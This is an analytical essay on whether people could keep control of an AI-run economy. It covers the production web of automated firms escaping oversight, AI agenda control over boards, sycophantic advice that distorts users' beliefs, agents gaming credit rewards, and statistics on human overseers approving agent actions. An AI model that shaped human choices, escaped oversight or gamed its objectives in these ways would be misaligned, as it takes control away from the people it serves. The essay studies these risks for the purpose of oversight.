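AI tutors might also make training more attractive. If they cut the waterworks recruit's training from four years to two, the cost would fall to $60,000, and the extra pay would be worth about $105,000 even with a 10% chance each year that the job is automated. With a 20% chance, the extra pay would be worth only about $38,000, and the city would have to pay people to learn a job they might never do, as governments already do with military reservists.

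## Whether people could redirect what an AI-run economy produces

Redirecting an AI-run economy means changing what the AI systems produce, or for whom, while leaving them running. For example, an AI system might run a waterworks well but send too much water to data centres and too little to farms. People would need to get it to send more of the water to farms, but they wouldn't need to halt it or train anyone to replace it. Redirection works only if people's choices reach the systems that make production decisions and change those decisions.

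In Alexander's example, an automated company stops selling batteries for family cars and instead supplies them for trucks that haul raw materials. If people wanted the batteries to go to city buses, they could try to redirect them in five ways.

| Instrument | What carries the signal | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | People buy more bus tickets, so bus companies order more batteries | People account for too little of all spending |
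| Taxes and subsidies | Bus batteries become more profitable than truck batteries | Firms hide their trades, move abroad or pursue something other than profit |
| Regulation | A quota for bus batteries, with fines for missing it | Inspectors can't tell what firms are doing |
| Public ownership | The state, as shareholder, instructs the AI manager | Officials know too little to check the result |
| Direct planning | An order for a set number of bus batteries | The planner lacks information, or only a few people can instruct it |

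All of these except purchases depend on governments, which already have less freedom to act than their legal powers suggest.

### How far spending reaches

American consumers account for around 70% of spending on final output, according to the figure Kulveit and colleagues use. If they moved a tenth of their purchases from one kind of good to another, they would shift 7% of output. If their purchases made up only 7% of the total, the same change would shift 0.7% of output, and they would have to move every purchase they made to shift 7%.

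People might still get more of what they wanted for themselves. If the economy were also a hundred times larger, their 7% of spending would be worth ten times as much as their 70% is today. They would have plenty of say over their own dinners and holidays, but very little over the other 93%, which would largely determine how much land went to data centres.

Consumers now influence more than the 70% of spending that is their own, because firms build factories for the customers they expect. If families switch from cars to buses, firms invest in bus factories. In an AI-run economy, this extra influence would depend on whether the things machines bought were still used, a few steps along the supply chain, to make something people bought.

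People can also move their money and change little because other buyers take what they leave. Suppose households use less electricity, which would cut total demand by 10% at the current price. The price falls, so power stations produce somewhat less and other customers use somewhat more. The part of the cut that reaches production is:

supply response / (supply response + demand response)

Each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. If both are 1, production falls by 5%. If the demand response is instead 4, because AI-run firms buy much more power when its price falls, production falls by only 2%.

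### Taxes, rules and public ownership

Governments can tax spending that consumers don't control. If people's purchases were 7% of the total, a 5% tax on the other 93% would raise about 4.7% of output, as long as firms kept buying as much as before. A government that spent the money on buses would redirect more than six times as much output as people could by changing a tenth of their own purchases. Taxes and subsidies also change which products are profitable. AI managers that pursue profit might respond to such a change within hours, which would make taxes and subsidies more powerful than they are now.

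Rules can work even on firms that don't seek profit, but only if someone can see what the firms are doing. Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA* that American regulators protect people from unsafe food and drugs by testing products and by requiring shops and pharmacies to keep legible records. At the time, the United States had no regulator with comparable reach over algorithms. An inspector could count the batteries a factory shipped to bus companies, but would find it much harder to find out why an AI system had turned down a bus company's order.

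Public ownership would let the state give orders without writing a law for each one. But officials, like private shareholders, would often know too little to direct an AI manager. They would also need a clear aim other than profit and a way to check whether the company was meeting it. Otherwise, the company would probably keep supplying whichever customers paid most.

### The production web

Critch's earlier *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a fictional economy in which all these instruments fail. Companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals. Automated companies respond to one another faster than people can, so they prefer to trade among themselves. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls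 a production web. For a while the web also sells people many cheap goods, so nobody can easily show that it is doing harm. Eventually it uses up farmland, water and oxygen.

The story resembles Alexander's ascended economy, but it gives a fuller reason for the drift, which is that fast firms gain by dealing with each other. It leaves open what happens to the profits.

Suppose the web produces goods worth $100 billion a year and uses $40 billion of them to replace materials and worn-out machines, leaving a surplus of $60 billion. If governments tax a quarter of the surplus and owners take a third of the rest, each gets $15 billion. Most of that $30 billion would pay for things people want, which would give firms a reason to make them. For the human part to fall to $1 billion, governments and owners together would have to collect less than 2% of the surplus.

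Trade among machines therefore doesn't cut people out by itself. While people still owned the firms and governments still had the right to tax them, a loop could sustain itself with hardly any regard for people only under these conditions:

- The firms can get power, land, raw materials and spare parts from one another.
- Owners leave nearly all the profits in the firms, or put their dividends straight back into them.
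- Governments collect little tax, or spend it on the web's own products, such as data centres and automated weapons.

Owners could have a good reason to wait for their money. A firm that earns 20% a year on its capital and reinvests all of it grows to 6.2 times its size in ten years, while one that pays out half grows to 2.6 times. Waiting does no harm if the owners can still collect at the end, but the web may become too strong or too hard to understand before they try.

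Critics of the story ask why a firm that served its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Critch answers that each board tells its AI chief executive to consult it less often, because consultation slows the company down. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree on it. This explains how boards could lose track of what their firms do, but not why they would stop asking for dividends. An instruction to pay dividends is among the easiest to check, because shareholders can see whether the money has arrived.

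Governments might give up their share more readily. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. In another, the companies switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for auditors. A tax on profits would be hard to collect under those conditions. But mines, power stations and warehouses can't move abroad quickly, and a government can meter a factory's electricity without understanding its accounts. A web of companies that makes physical goods should be easier to tax than one that trades only in software, unless governments compete to offer it the lowest rates.

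### How the United States switched to war production

The United States redirected much of its economy in the months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The government froze car sales on 1 January 1942, and President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board on 16 January to direct industry. Factories made no cars from February 1942 until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. An essay on San Jose State University's website says that Americans bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941, and 139 in 1943.

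Government orders replaced the missing customers. In the first half of 1942, the government issued contracts worth more than the country's entire 1941 output, according to Macmillan's *Conversion to a War Economy*. Within months, 90% of General Motors' business came from the government, EBSCO reports. The encyclopedia article *War Production Board* puts the value of the weapons and supplies that the board oversaw between 1942 and 1945 at $183 billion, or about 40% of the world's munitions.

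According to *Production Miracles*, the government relied on three main powers. It spent roughly $240 billion over five years on war production. It limited the output of non-essential goods, from passenger cars to toys. It also decided who got steel, copper and aluminium. Factories couldn't make products such as refrigerators without metal, so this gave the government influence even over companies it had never inspected.

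Besides their powers, officials needed the cooperation of firms and workers. Many contracts guaranteed companies a profit, and unions pledged not to strike, though coal miners walked out in 1943 to demand higher pay. The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942) records that in February 1942 the board's leaders met the editors of trade papers to explain why and how firms should convert to war production.

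The government could stop an industry within weeks, but it often coordinated the new ones poorly. Shipyards expanded much faster than the steel industry could supply them, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*, and the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, let the military take back control over which orders came first.

AI systems might handle that second task much better, and a factory full of adaptable robots could probably change products faster than one full of specialised machine tools. But in 1942 the government had exceptional public support and many unemployed people it could put to work. People at every level understood its orders and carried them out. A peacetime majority that wanted more buses would have much less support, and in an AI-run economy it would depend on machines to carry out its orders.

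### Hayek's argument and AI planning

A government at war can plan by ordering tanks. Planning how much peppermint ice cream each shop should stock is much harder. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could make such decisions well. He was criticising the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could direct an economy by setting prices. Lange suggested the board could find the right prices by trial and error.

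Hayek replied that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people. One person knows of a lorry about to travel half empty, while another knows which machine is standing idle. Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and much of it is out of date by the time it reaches the planner. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and people use less of it, even without knowing why.

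AI weakens this argument in two ways, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it can process far more information at once than any person. Their model applies to organisations such as a café chain, with a headquarters and *N* local managers. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the chain creates more value when they own their cafés. If the knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is sure to create more value when:

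*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here *λ* is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, *α* is the fraction of that effort's value before coordination that the manager could get without headquarters, and *K* is the number of cafés headquarters can follow. With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* must exceed 12 if headquarters can follow only ten cafés, but only 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

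Retailers have moved in this direction for decades. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and managers there decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of their market has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

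But Mrs. Fields could buy flour and hire staff at prices set by other people's choices, while a planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices to copy. HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects to AI planning on similar grounds, arguing that property, prices and profit generate information as well as carry it. For example, AI could count every battery in every warehouse, but people may not know how cheaply firms can make a new kind of battery until firms compete to build it. An essay on the University at Buffalo website adds that a planner would have to keep track of what all the other AI systems were doing. AI would therefore increase both what a planner can know and what it has to know.

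Retail provides good evidence that AI can plan within very large companies, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a whole economy. Even the planning that AI has already made practical could affect people's control over production. A government can instruct one headquarters that decides for a thousand shops more easily than it can instruct a thousand managers, but the headquarters is also better placed to lobby the government. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can become political power in this way, especially if the same companies control the information people see.

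### A planner that takes instructions

The law professor Parson (2020), in *Max*, imagines an AI system called Max that runs an economy to promote human welfare. He assumes that Max has unlimited computing power, but not unlimited data, and compares three ways it could work:

- Max tells every firm what to make. Parson rejects this because human managers who know more than Max about their own factories would use that knowledge for their own ends, as they did under earlier planning systems.
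- Max sets every price and lets firms decide how to produce. Managers then have a reason to cut costs, but Max has to work out prices that markets would otherwise reveal.
- Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy for the deal's effects on everyone else. Economists call such charges Pigovian, after Arthur Pigou.

Parson prefers the Pigovian version, which would adjust prices without anyone having to plan the number of batteries. If a truck battery sold for $100 and making it did $15 of damage to a river, the buyer would pay $115. If a bus battery reduced traffic for everyone else, its buyer would pay less than the agreed price.

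People would still have to tell Max what to count as welfare. Parson suggests that they could do most of this by choosing a few numbers: how much weight to give the worst off, the future, avoiding risk, and goods other than consumption, such as a clean environment. A legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set these numbers. Each number would have far-reaching effects. For example, if making a battery will do $1,000 of damage in 50 years, Max should add $608 to its price when people discount the future by 1% a year, but only $87 when they discount it by 5%.

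Anyone who could quietly influence Max would gain enormous power, and Parson considers this the biggest risk in choosing its goals. In a $30 trillion economy, moving just 0.1% of output to one company would be worth $30 billion a year. Setting Max's goals as a few broad numbers leaves little room for such favours, but turning those numbers into the tax on a particular battery takes many technical steps. A small team that controlled those steps could decide almost everything except the numbers themselves.

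Whether people would have more control under Max than in a market depends on the kind of outcome they want. Suppose a tenth of households want beans for dinner and the rest want beef. In a market, both groups can get what they want, whereas a planner that took orders from the majority might provide only beef. No household can buy a clean river or a country with fewer data centres, but a majority could instruct a planner to deliver both. The Pigovian version could in principle provide both kinds of control, because people would still choose their own dinners. However, people would then have to control whoever instructs Max, and they would be better off only if they could replace those instructors and check that Max obeyed them.

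Parson doubts that any country would adopt Max by political choice without a severe crisis. He considers another route, in which a few companies come to plan much of the economy, the public finds their power intolerable, and the state takes over their AI systems and data. The state might then find that systems built to predict what people will buy can't measure how well they live.

### Separate markets for AI agents, or public control of their inputs

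Governments could also try to redirect AI systems without putting one planner in charge of the whole economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes "sandbox economies", markets in which AI agents trade with one another, partly separated from the human economy. The agents might use their own currency, and regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money.

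The separation is meant to contain accidents. Critch and Russell recount how, in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped over $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. A crash in a market with its own currency might do less damage outside that market.

People could also use a special currency to influence what the economy produces. If each person's agent received 1,000 credits a month to bid for computing time, a billionaire's agent would start with the same budget as a nurse's. A public body could pay agents credits for progress on a shared goal, such as cleaner rivers, in what Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy. They acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget, and that agents may find ways to earn credits without making the rivers cleaner. Equal budgets would also do little to equalize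 influence if the billionaire could freely buy more credits with dollars.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The important decision is what may cross the boundary. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides the boundary into six gates that governments could open, close or make conditional: legal standing, finance, digital networks, the physical world, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and jobs. The gates affect one another, since an agent with access to a bank account can do much more if it can also earn money and buy computing power. No single company or government controls the whole boundary, so it may open further than any of them intended.

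Separating an AI-run economy from the human one could even help a production web form. In Critch's story, automated firms begin using their own currencies and human auditors can no longer track them. A sandbox economy would avoid this only if public authorities could read its records and decide how much energy, land and ordinary money went into it.

In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that the public should choose AI systems' objectives democratically. An AI system maximises some measurable objective, he notes, but people have different objectives, so almost anything the system does leaves some of them better off and others worse off. A pricing system that maximises profit, for example, may help shareholders at customers' expense. No technical method can settle how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. To choose the objectives, he adds,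 people need control of the data and computing infrastructure on which AI systems depend.

Changing the objectives of AI systems would redirect the economy more directly than separation, because a system with a new objective would make different choices wherever it traded. It would also affect systems that never sell to consumers. It could fail if a system pursued something other than its stated objective, or if firms moved their computing to another country.

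Democratic control would also take a great deal of people's time. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, supports citizens' assemblies on where and how AI should be used, but accepts that democratic decisions take considerable resources and that there are thousands of algorithms, many of them unimportant. He also warns that experts who advise an assembly can capture it unless other experts compete with them.

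The two proposals could work together. Kasy wants public control of computing infrastructure, and one of Donnat's gates covers computing power and energy. A government could supply computing power and electricity only to AI systems with publicly approved objectives, much as the War Production Board supplied steel only for approved uses. It would not have to track every trade between machines, but it would need to control enough of the world's chips and power stations that firms couldn't buy elsewhere.

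## Measuring how much say people have

Even a government that controlled the chips and the electricity would need a way to tell whether people's influence over the economy was growing or shrinking. The labour share measures only one channel of that influence, and only roughly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research institute RAND, write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist for the loss of human decision-making to AI. They propose measures that could apply to a company board, a parliament or an army.

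### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions when their members want different things. They describe a decision-making body by its decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. They would track three things over time:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle a decision
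- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems

On a board of five directors that decides by majority, any three can pass a motion, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to those coalitions as AI systems replace people on the board.

| AI directors | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
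|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number of all-human coalitions falls most with the first AI director, from ten to four, but control doesn't pass to the AI directors until there are three of them. With one AI director, any three of the four remaining people can still pass what they like. With two, the three remaining people can do so only if they all agree. With three, people can no longer pass anything by themselves, and the AI directors can pass whatever they agree on.

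Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which AI reduces human agency. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as they do in the table. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the company abolished two seats instead of giving them to AI systems, every minimal coalition would still be all human but would shrink from three members to two. In AI agenda control, people may keep every vote while AI systems determine which options reach them.

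The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system, one human owner, or all twelve members of a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict. The end state is therefore alarming only when the coalition is small or contains few people. If AI systems made up the coalition, people would need the systems' consent to get power back, as Boudreaux points out in an interview with RAND.

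To keep bodies away from this state, Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. How much say such a rule gives people depends heavily on its details. Suppose three of the five directors are AI systems, and a motion needs a majority that includes at least one person. The AI directors can no longer act alone, and the two people can block a motion if both refuse, but they still can't pass one without AI support.

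### What a vote is worth

A list of coalitions doesn't directly show how much each member matters. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring this by assuming that everyone else votes yes or no at random and calculating the chance that the member's vote is pivotal, meaning that it would change the result. He applied the idea to the board of Nassau County in New York, where members had different numbers of votes. Three of the six members together held 25 of the 115 votes, but none of them could change an outcome, because any two of the other three members had a majority.

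On the board of five, a director's vote is pivotal when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, or 37.5%. This equals Dahl's measure of power, the difference between a motion's probability of passing if the director votes for it (11/16) and if the director votes against it (5/16). The Banzhaf index divides each member's chance of being pivotal by the total for all members, so each director has 20% of the voting power, and two AI directors who vote independently have 40%.

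If the two AI directors always vote together, they act as one member with two votes. They are pivotal whenever one or two of the three people vote yes, which is 6 of 8 cases, or 75%. Each person is pivotal in only 2 of 8 cases, or 25%. The pair's share of the power is 75 / (75 + 3 × 25), or 50%. Each person has lost a third of their chance of changing the result, although the board has the same members. Three AI directors would have 60% of the power if they voted independently and all of it if they always voted together.

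AI directors could easily vote alike, especially if they ran on the same model. The two agents that managed Anthropic's office shop shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises the same concern about society as a whole, because a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. Whoever shaped the model would then hold some of the real authority. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to the collective decisions that people repeatedly make while building a machine-learning system. A full count of decisive coalitions might have to include the developer's staff as well as the board.

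An AI system can have voting power without a seat on the board. If two human directors always follow the same AI adviser, the adviser has 50% of the voting power, the same as the pair of AI directors, even though the company's records list five people. If three directors follow it, it decides every vote. Anyone applying these measures should therefore check how directors vote and whose advice they follow, as well as who they are. Voting records would also help correct for the index's main simplification, which is to assume that members vote at random. Real directors agree about most things, and an AI director that always sided with the chair would have less separate influence than the index suggests.

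### Who chooses the options

Suppose all five directors are people who make up their own minds, and an AI system only prepares their papers. The company can make batteries for cars, buses or trucks. Two directors prefer cars to buses and buses to trucks. Two others prefer buses to trucks and trucks to cars. The fifth prefers trucks to cars and cars to buses. The board has time to consider only two products, and the AI system chooses which two.

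| Product left out | Result of the vote |
|---|---|
| Trucks | Cars beat buses, 3–2 |
| Cars | Buses beat trucks, 4–1 |
| Buses | Trucks beat cars, 3–2 |

The AI system can get any of the three results by leaving out the right product. Yet its share of the voting power is zero, because all ten minimal coalitions consist only of people.

This works because the majority's preferences run in a circle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, any method that always turns people's rankings into a consistent group ranking, and meets a few other mild conditions, must let one person decide everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most researchers now use such results to study the trade-offs between conditions, not as proof that good collective decisions are impossible.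 One of those trade-offs complicates Moon and Boudreaux's measures. A body that spreads power over many coalitions is far from their end state, but it can also have circular majorities, which whoever sets the agenda can exploit.

Circular majorities may be uncommon. Without one, an AI system could get its way only by hiding an option that most directors would have preferred. In the interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms and says it would be practically invisible, because people never learn about the options that AI excludes.

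Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the human "in the loop" often only reviews outputs at the end of a chain of decisions, after earlier choices of objectives and constraints have shaped them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, child welfare staff use risk scores from a machine-learning system when screening cases. Santoro also points to Los Angeles and New York, where AI-enabled systems continuously adjust traffic signals without waiting for anyone's approval. His examples show that software shapes what officials see, but not that officials would have decided differently with other information.

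An auditor could estimate that difference by looking at what the AI system left out. Suppose it screens 300 lithium suppliers and shows the board three. The auditor picks 30 of the other 297 at random and asks the directors whether they would have preferred any of them to the three they saw. If the directors would have preferred 5% of the rejected suppliers, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one of those. This audit can't find suppliers missing from the list of 300, so if the same AI system compiled the list, someone else would have to search for suppliers independently.

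### Three measures of AI's part in the economy

A whole economy has no members to count, as a board or parliament does, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of corporate decisions AI makes, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Existing data are enough to measure only a narrow version of AI's share of GDP.

Statisticians could add up what AI companies earn from selling their services, though this would miss systems that firms build for their own use. The total would also be a poor guide to how much work AI does. Suppose a law firm charges a client $60,000 to review documents and used to pay its staff $50,000 to do it. It now pays $1,000 for an AI service that does the whole job, so AI's share of the bill is under 2%. If competition later drives the bill down to $2,000, AI's share rises to 50%, although AI does the same work.

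The fraction of decisions that AI makes depends on how one counts them. Suppose a retailer's AI system places 10,000 orders for stock at $50 each while the human board approves one takeover for $1 billion. The AI has made 99.99% of the decisions by number but 0.05% by value. AI companies can examine decisions made with their own products. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A firm could apply the same method to its own purchasing or hiring, but nobody has such data for companies in general.

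Unsupervised spending is the hardest to measure. A bank knows which account paid, but usually not whether a person or a program decided to pay. AI companies may not know either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that customers were using the company's models to trade cryptocurrency, but that the company could not tell whether anyone carried out the trades. The amount also depends on what counts as supervision. If a manager approves a monthly budget of $1 million and an AI system makes 20,000 purchases within it, the unsupervised amount could be nothing or the whole million. Regulators could settle this by requiring firms to label each payment with the last person who approved it and what that person saw.

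Even perfect figures would measure how much AI does rather than how much people control. A food supply where AI systems obey people would score the same as one where they block people, because in both the AI systems make every decision and do all the spending. The measures are most useful as a warning of where to look. For instance, a rise in unsupervised spending on electricity would be a good reason to check whether people could still redirect that spending.

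### How many outcomes people could reach

A measure from robotics comes closer to counterfactual control. In 2005 the computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. In symbols:

empowerment = the maximum of *I*(action; later state) over all ways of choosing actions

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits an observer would learn about the action from seeing only the later state. If a household can order any of eight dinners and always gets what it ordered, an observer can tell the order from the dinner, and the household's empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it gets the same dinner whatever it orders, the observer learns nothing about the order, and the household's empowerment is zero.

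Empowerment also depends on reliability. If the household can order beef or beans and gets its choice 90% of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. At 50% it is zero, for the same reason that a coin toss gave people no control over their diet. But a supplier that always swapped the two foods would score a full bit, because people could in principle learn to order the one they didn't want.

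Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure lacks a clear connection to people's ability to achieve goals. Their alternative lists the goals a person might have and estimates the chance of attaining each one, given a model of how people really behave. If people went on ordering what they wanted, the contrary supplier would put neither diet within reach. The person's power, again in bits, is:

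power = log₂ of the sum over all goals of (chance of attaining the goal)²

Squaring the chance of success gives more weight to goals that people can reliably attain. Someone who could certainly attain either of two goals has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while someone who could pursue any of four goals with a 50% chance of success has log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham also reduce the chance for each step of delay. If each year of waiting cuts it by 10%, eight diets that people could certainly have after three years give them about 2.1 bits, compared with 3 bits if the diets were available at once. The result combines several of the measures of counterfactual control, including range, speed and reliability, in a single number.

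They then add up power across people in a way that favours those who have least:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum over all people of 2^(−power)

In the simplest version, with the inequality setting at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, their combined power is about zero, although the total number of bits is the same. A country would therefore score very low if a single shareholder could direct the whole food supply and nobody else had any say.

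Heitzig and Potham intend the measure as an objective for AI systems, which would try to keep people's power high without having to guess what they want. Of the four food supplies, with eight possible diets, the obedient one scores 3 bits and the blocking one scores zero, because people there can have only the diet they already eat. If each goal includes having enough to eat, the brittle supply also scores zero. Measures based on market shares or board seats do not distinguish these cases.

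But the persuading supply also scores 3 bits, because the measure doesn't account for how people came to choose a diet. The score also depends on how finely someone divides up the goals. A shopper choosing among 1,000 brands of noodles would have almost 10 bits of power and still have no say over farming. To calculate the measure for an economy, researchers would need a model that predicted what would happen if people pursued goals they have never pursued. They have such models for small simulated worlds, but nothing that reliable for a national food supply.

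### How AI advice can distort people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of influence exerted by the food supply that persuades people. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it gives them false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant to write to the council about a plan to clear a forest might send a letter that doesn't express what they think.

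Researchers can't observe a person's values in a transcript, so the study mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. An AI model did the rating on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort someone's view of reality, usually because the assistant enthusiastically confirmed what the person already believed. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this problem.

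Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they seemed to have done something that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the assistant.

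In a separate set of conversations, on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models changed during that time, but the people who gave feedback and how much they trusted AI may have changed too. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than the average conversation. A company that trained its assistants on short-term approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, much as Oberman's model predicts for an adviser that gains by building up reliance.

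The rates are low, and they come from personal conversations with one company's models, so they can't measure how far AI influences what a population wants from its economy. The definition also leaves out lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, Sharma and colleagues see no loss of empowerment when someone who has satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. That is reasonable for one traveller, but a navy that loses this skill loses a backup it would need if its satellites failed, and a study of conversations would not detect that loss.

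### How often people overrule AI agents

The most detailed records of people supervising AI at work come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of plans for a piece of work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off entirely.

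People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one human message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

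That interpretation fits other evidence. People whom a classifier rated as experts in a session's subject set off about 12 actions per message, compared with about five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. Delegating more can therefore be a sign of expertise. However, only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. People made 17% of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Counting every interruption as an act of control would overstate how often people changed the outcome.

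Less is known about agents outside Claude Code. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built with its models, such as editing a file or sending an email, and found that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were least involved where mistakes would be hardest to spot. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests can often catch an error before it does harm, which may not be true in supply chains or investment.

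Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. The last two matter because the override rate depends on what people get to see, so it is misleading on its own. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and asks a person about 100 of them, and the person refuses three. The override rate is 3%. If a new version asks about only the five most doubtful actions and the person refuses two, the rate rises to 40%, even though people now decide on 0.5% of the agent's actions instead of 10%. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

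Claude Code has moved in this direction. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have run by default in a mode where an automated check approves or blocks each action, and the person hears about it only in some cases. Anthropic says this is safer because people approve requests out of habit. It also has a commercial interest in the product working longer without interruption, but the 97% approval rate gives some support to its explanation. In future, the rate will cover only actions that the software refers to people.

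A 3% rejection rate can result from either thorough or poor review. In one firm, 3% of an agent's requests are harmful, and staff reject all of those and approve the rest. In another, 30% are harmful, but staff notice and reject only a tenth of them, so 27% of all requests are harmful ones that staff approved. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or staff may have stopped reading the requests. Setting a target rejection rate wouldn't help, because staff who had to reject 5% of requests could pick them at random.

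People who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading them, so habit probably explains at least some of the 97% approval rate for individual requests. But people may reject a sensible plan because they want something else, while they rarely have a reason to refuse a routine command to open a file. To tell whether people are paying attention or have just been lucky that the requests were harmless, a firm needs to know how many were harmful, so it can plant some harmful ones itself.

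## Testing control before it is needed

A firm that plants harmful requests finds out what its staff would do in a situation that might not otherwise arise. Every claim about counterfactual control needs a similar test, in which something is deliberately changed. For example, one food supply might provide less beef if people asked for less, while another would block the change. As long as people like beef, twenty years of records would look the same for both. A single request for less beef could reveal the difference.

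One successful test is weak evidence of reliability. A system that obeys 90% of instructions will usually pass a single test, but it would pass 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. Passing 29 varied tests in a row is therefore fair evidence that a system obeys more than 90% of instructions like those tested.

### Four ways to intervene

To test human overseers, someone outside their team can plant errors in the requests they review, then intercept any approved errors before they cause harm. A reasonable pass mark is 27 catches out of 30. Overseers who catch 95% of errors would pass about 94% of the time, while those who catch 70% would pass less than 1% of the time. The planted errors should be spread over several months, because a cluster would make overseers unusually alert. The main weakness is that testers can only plant errors they can think of. An AI system's own mistakes may be subtler,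 or may lie in information that never reaches the overseers.

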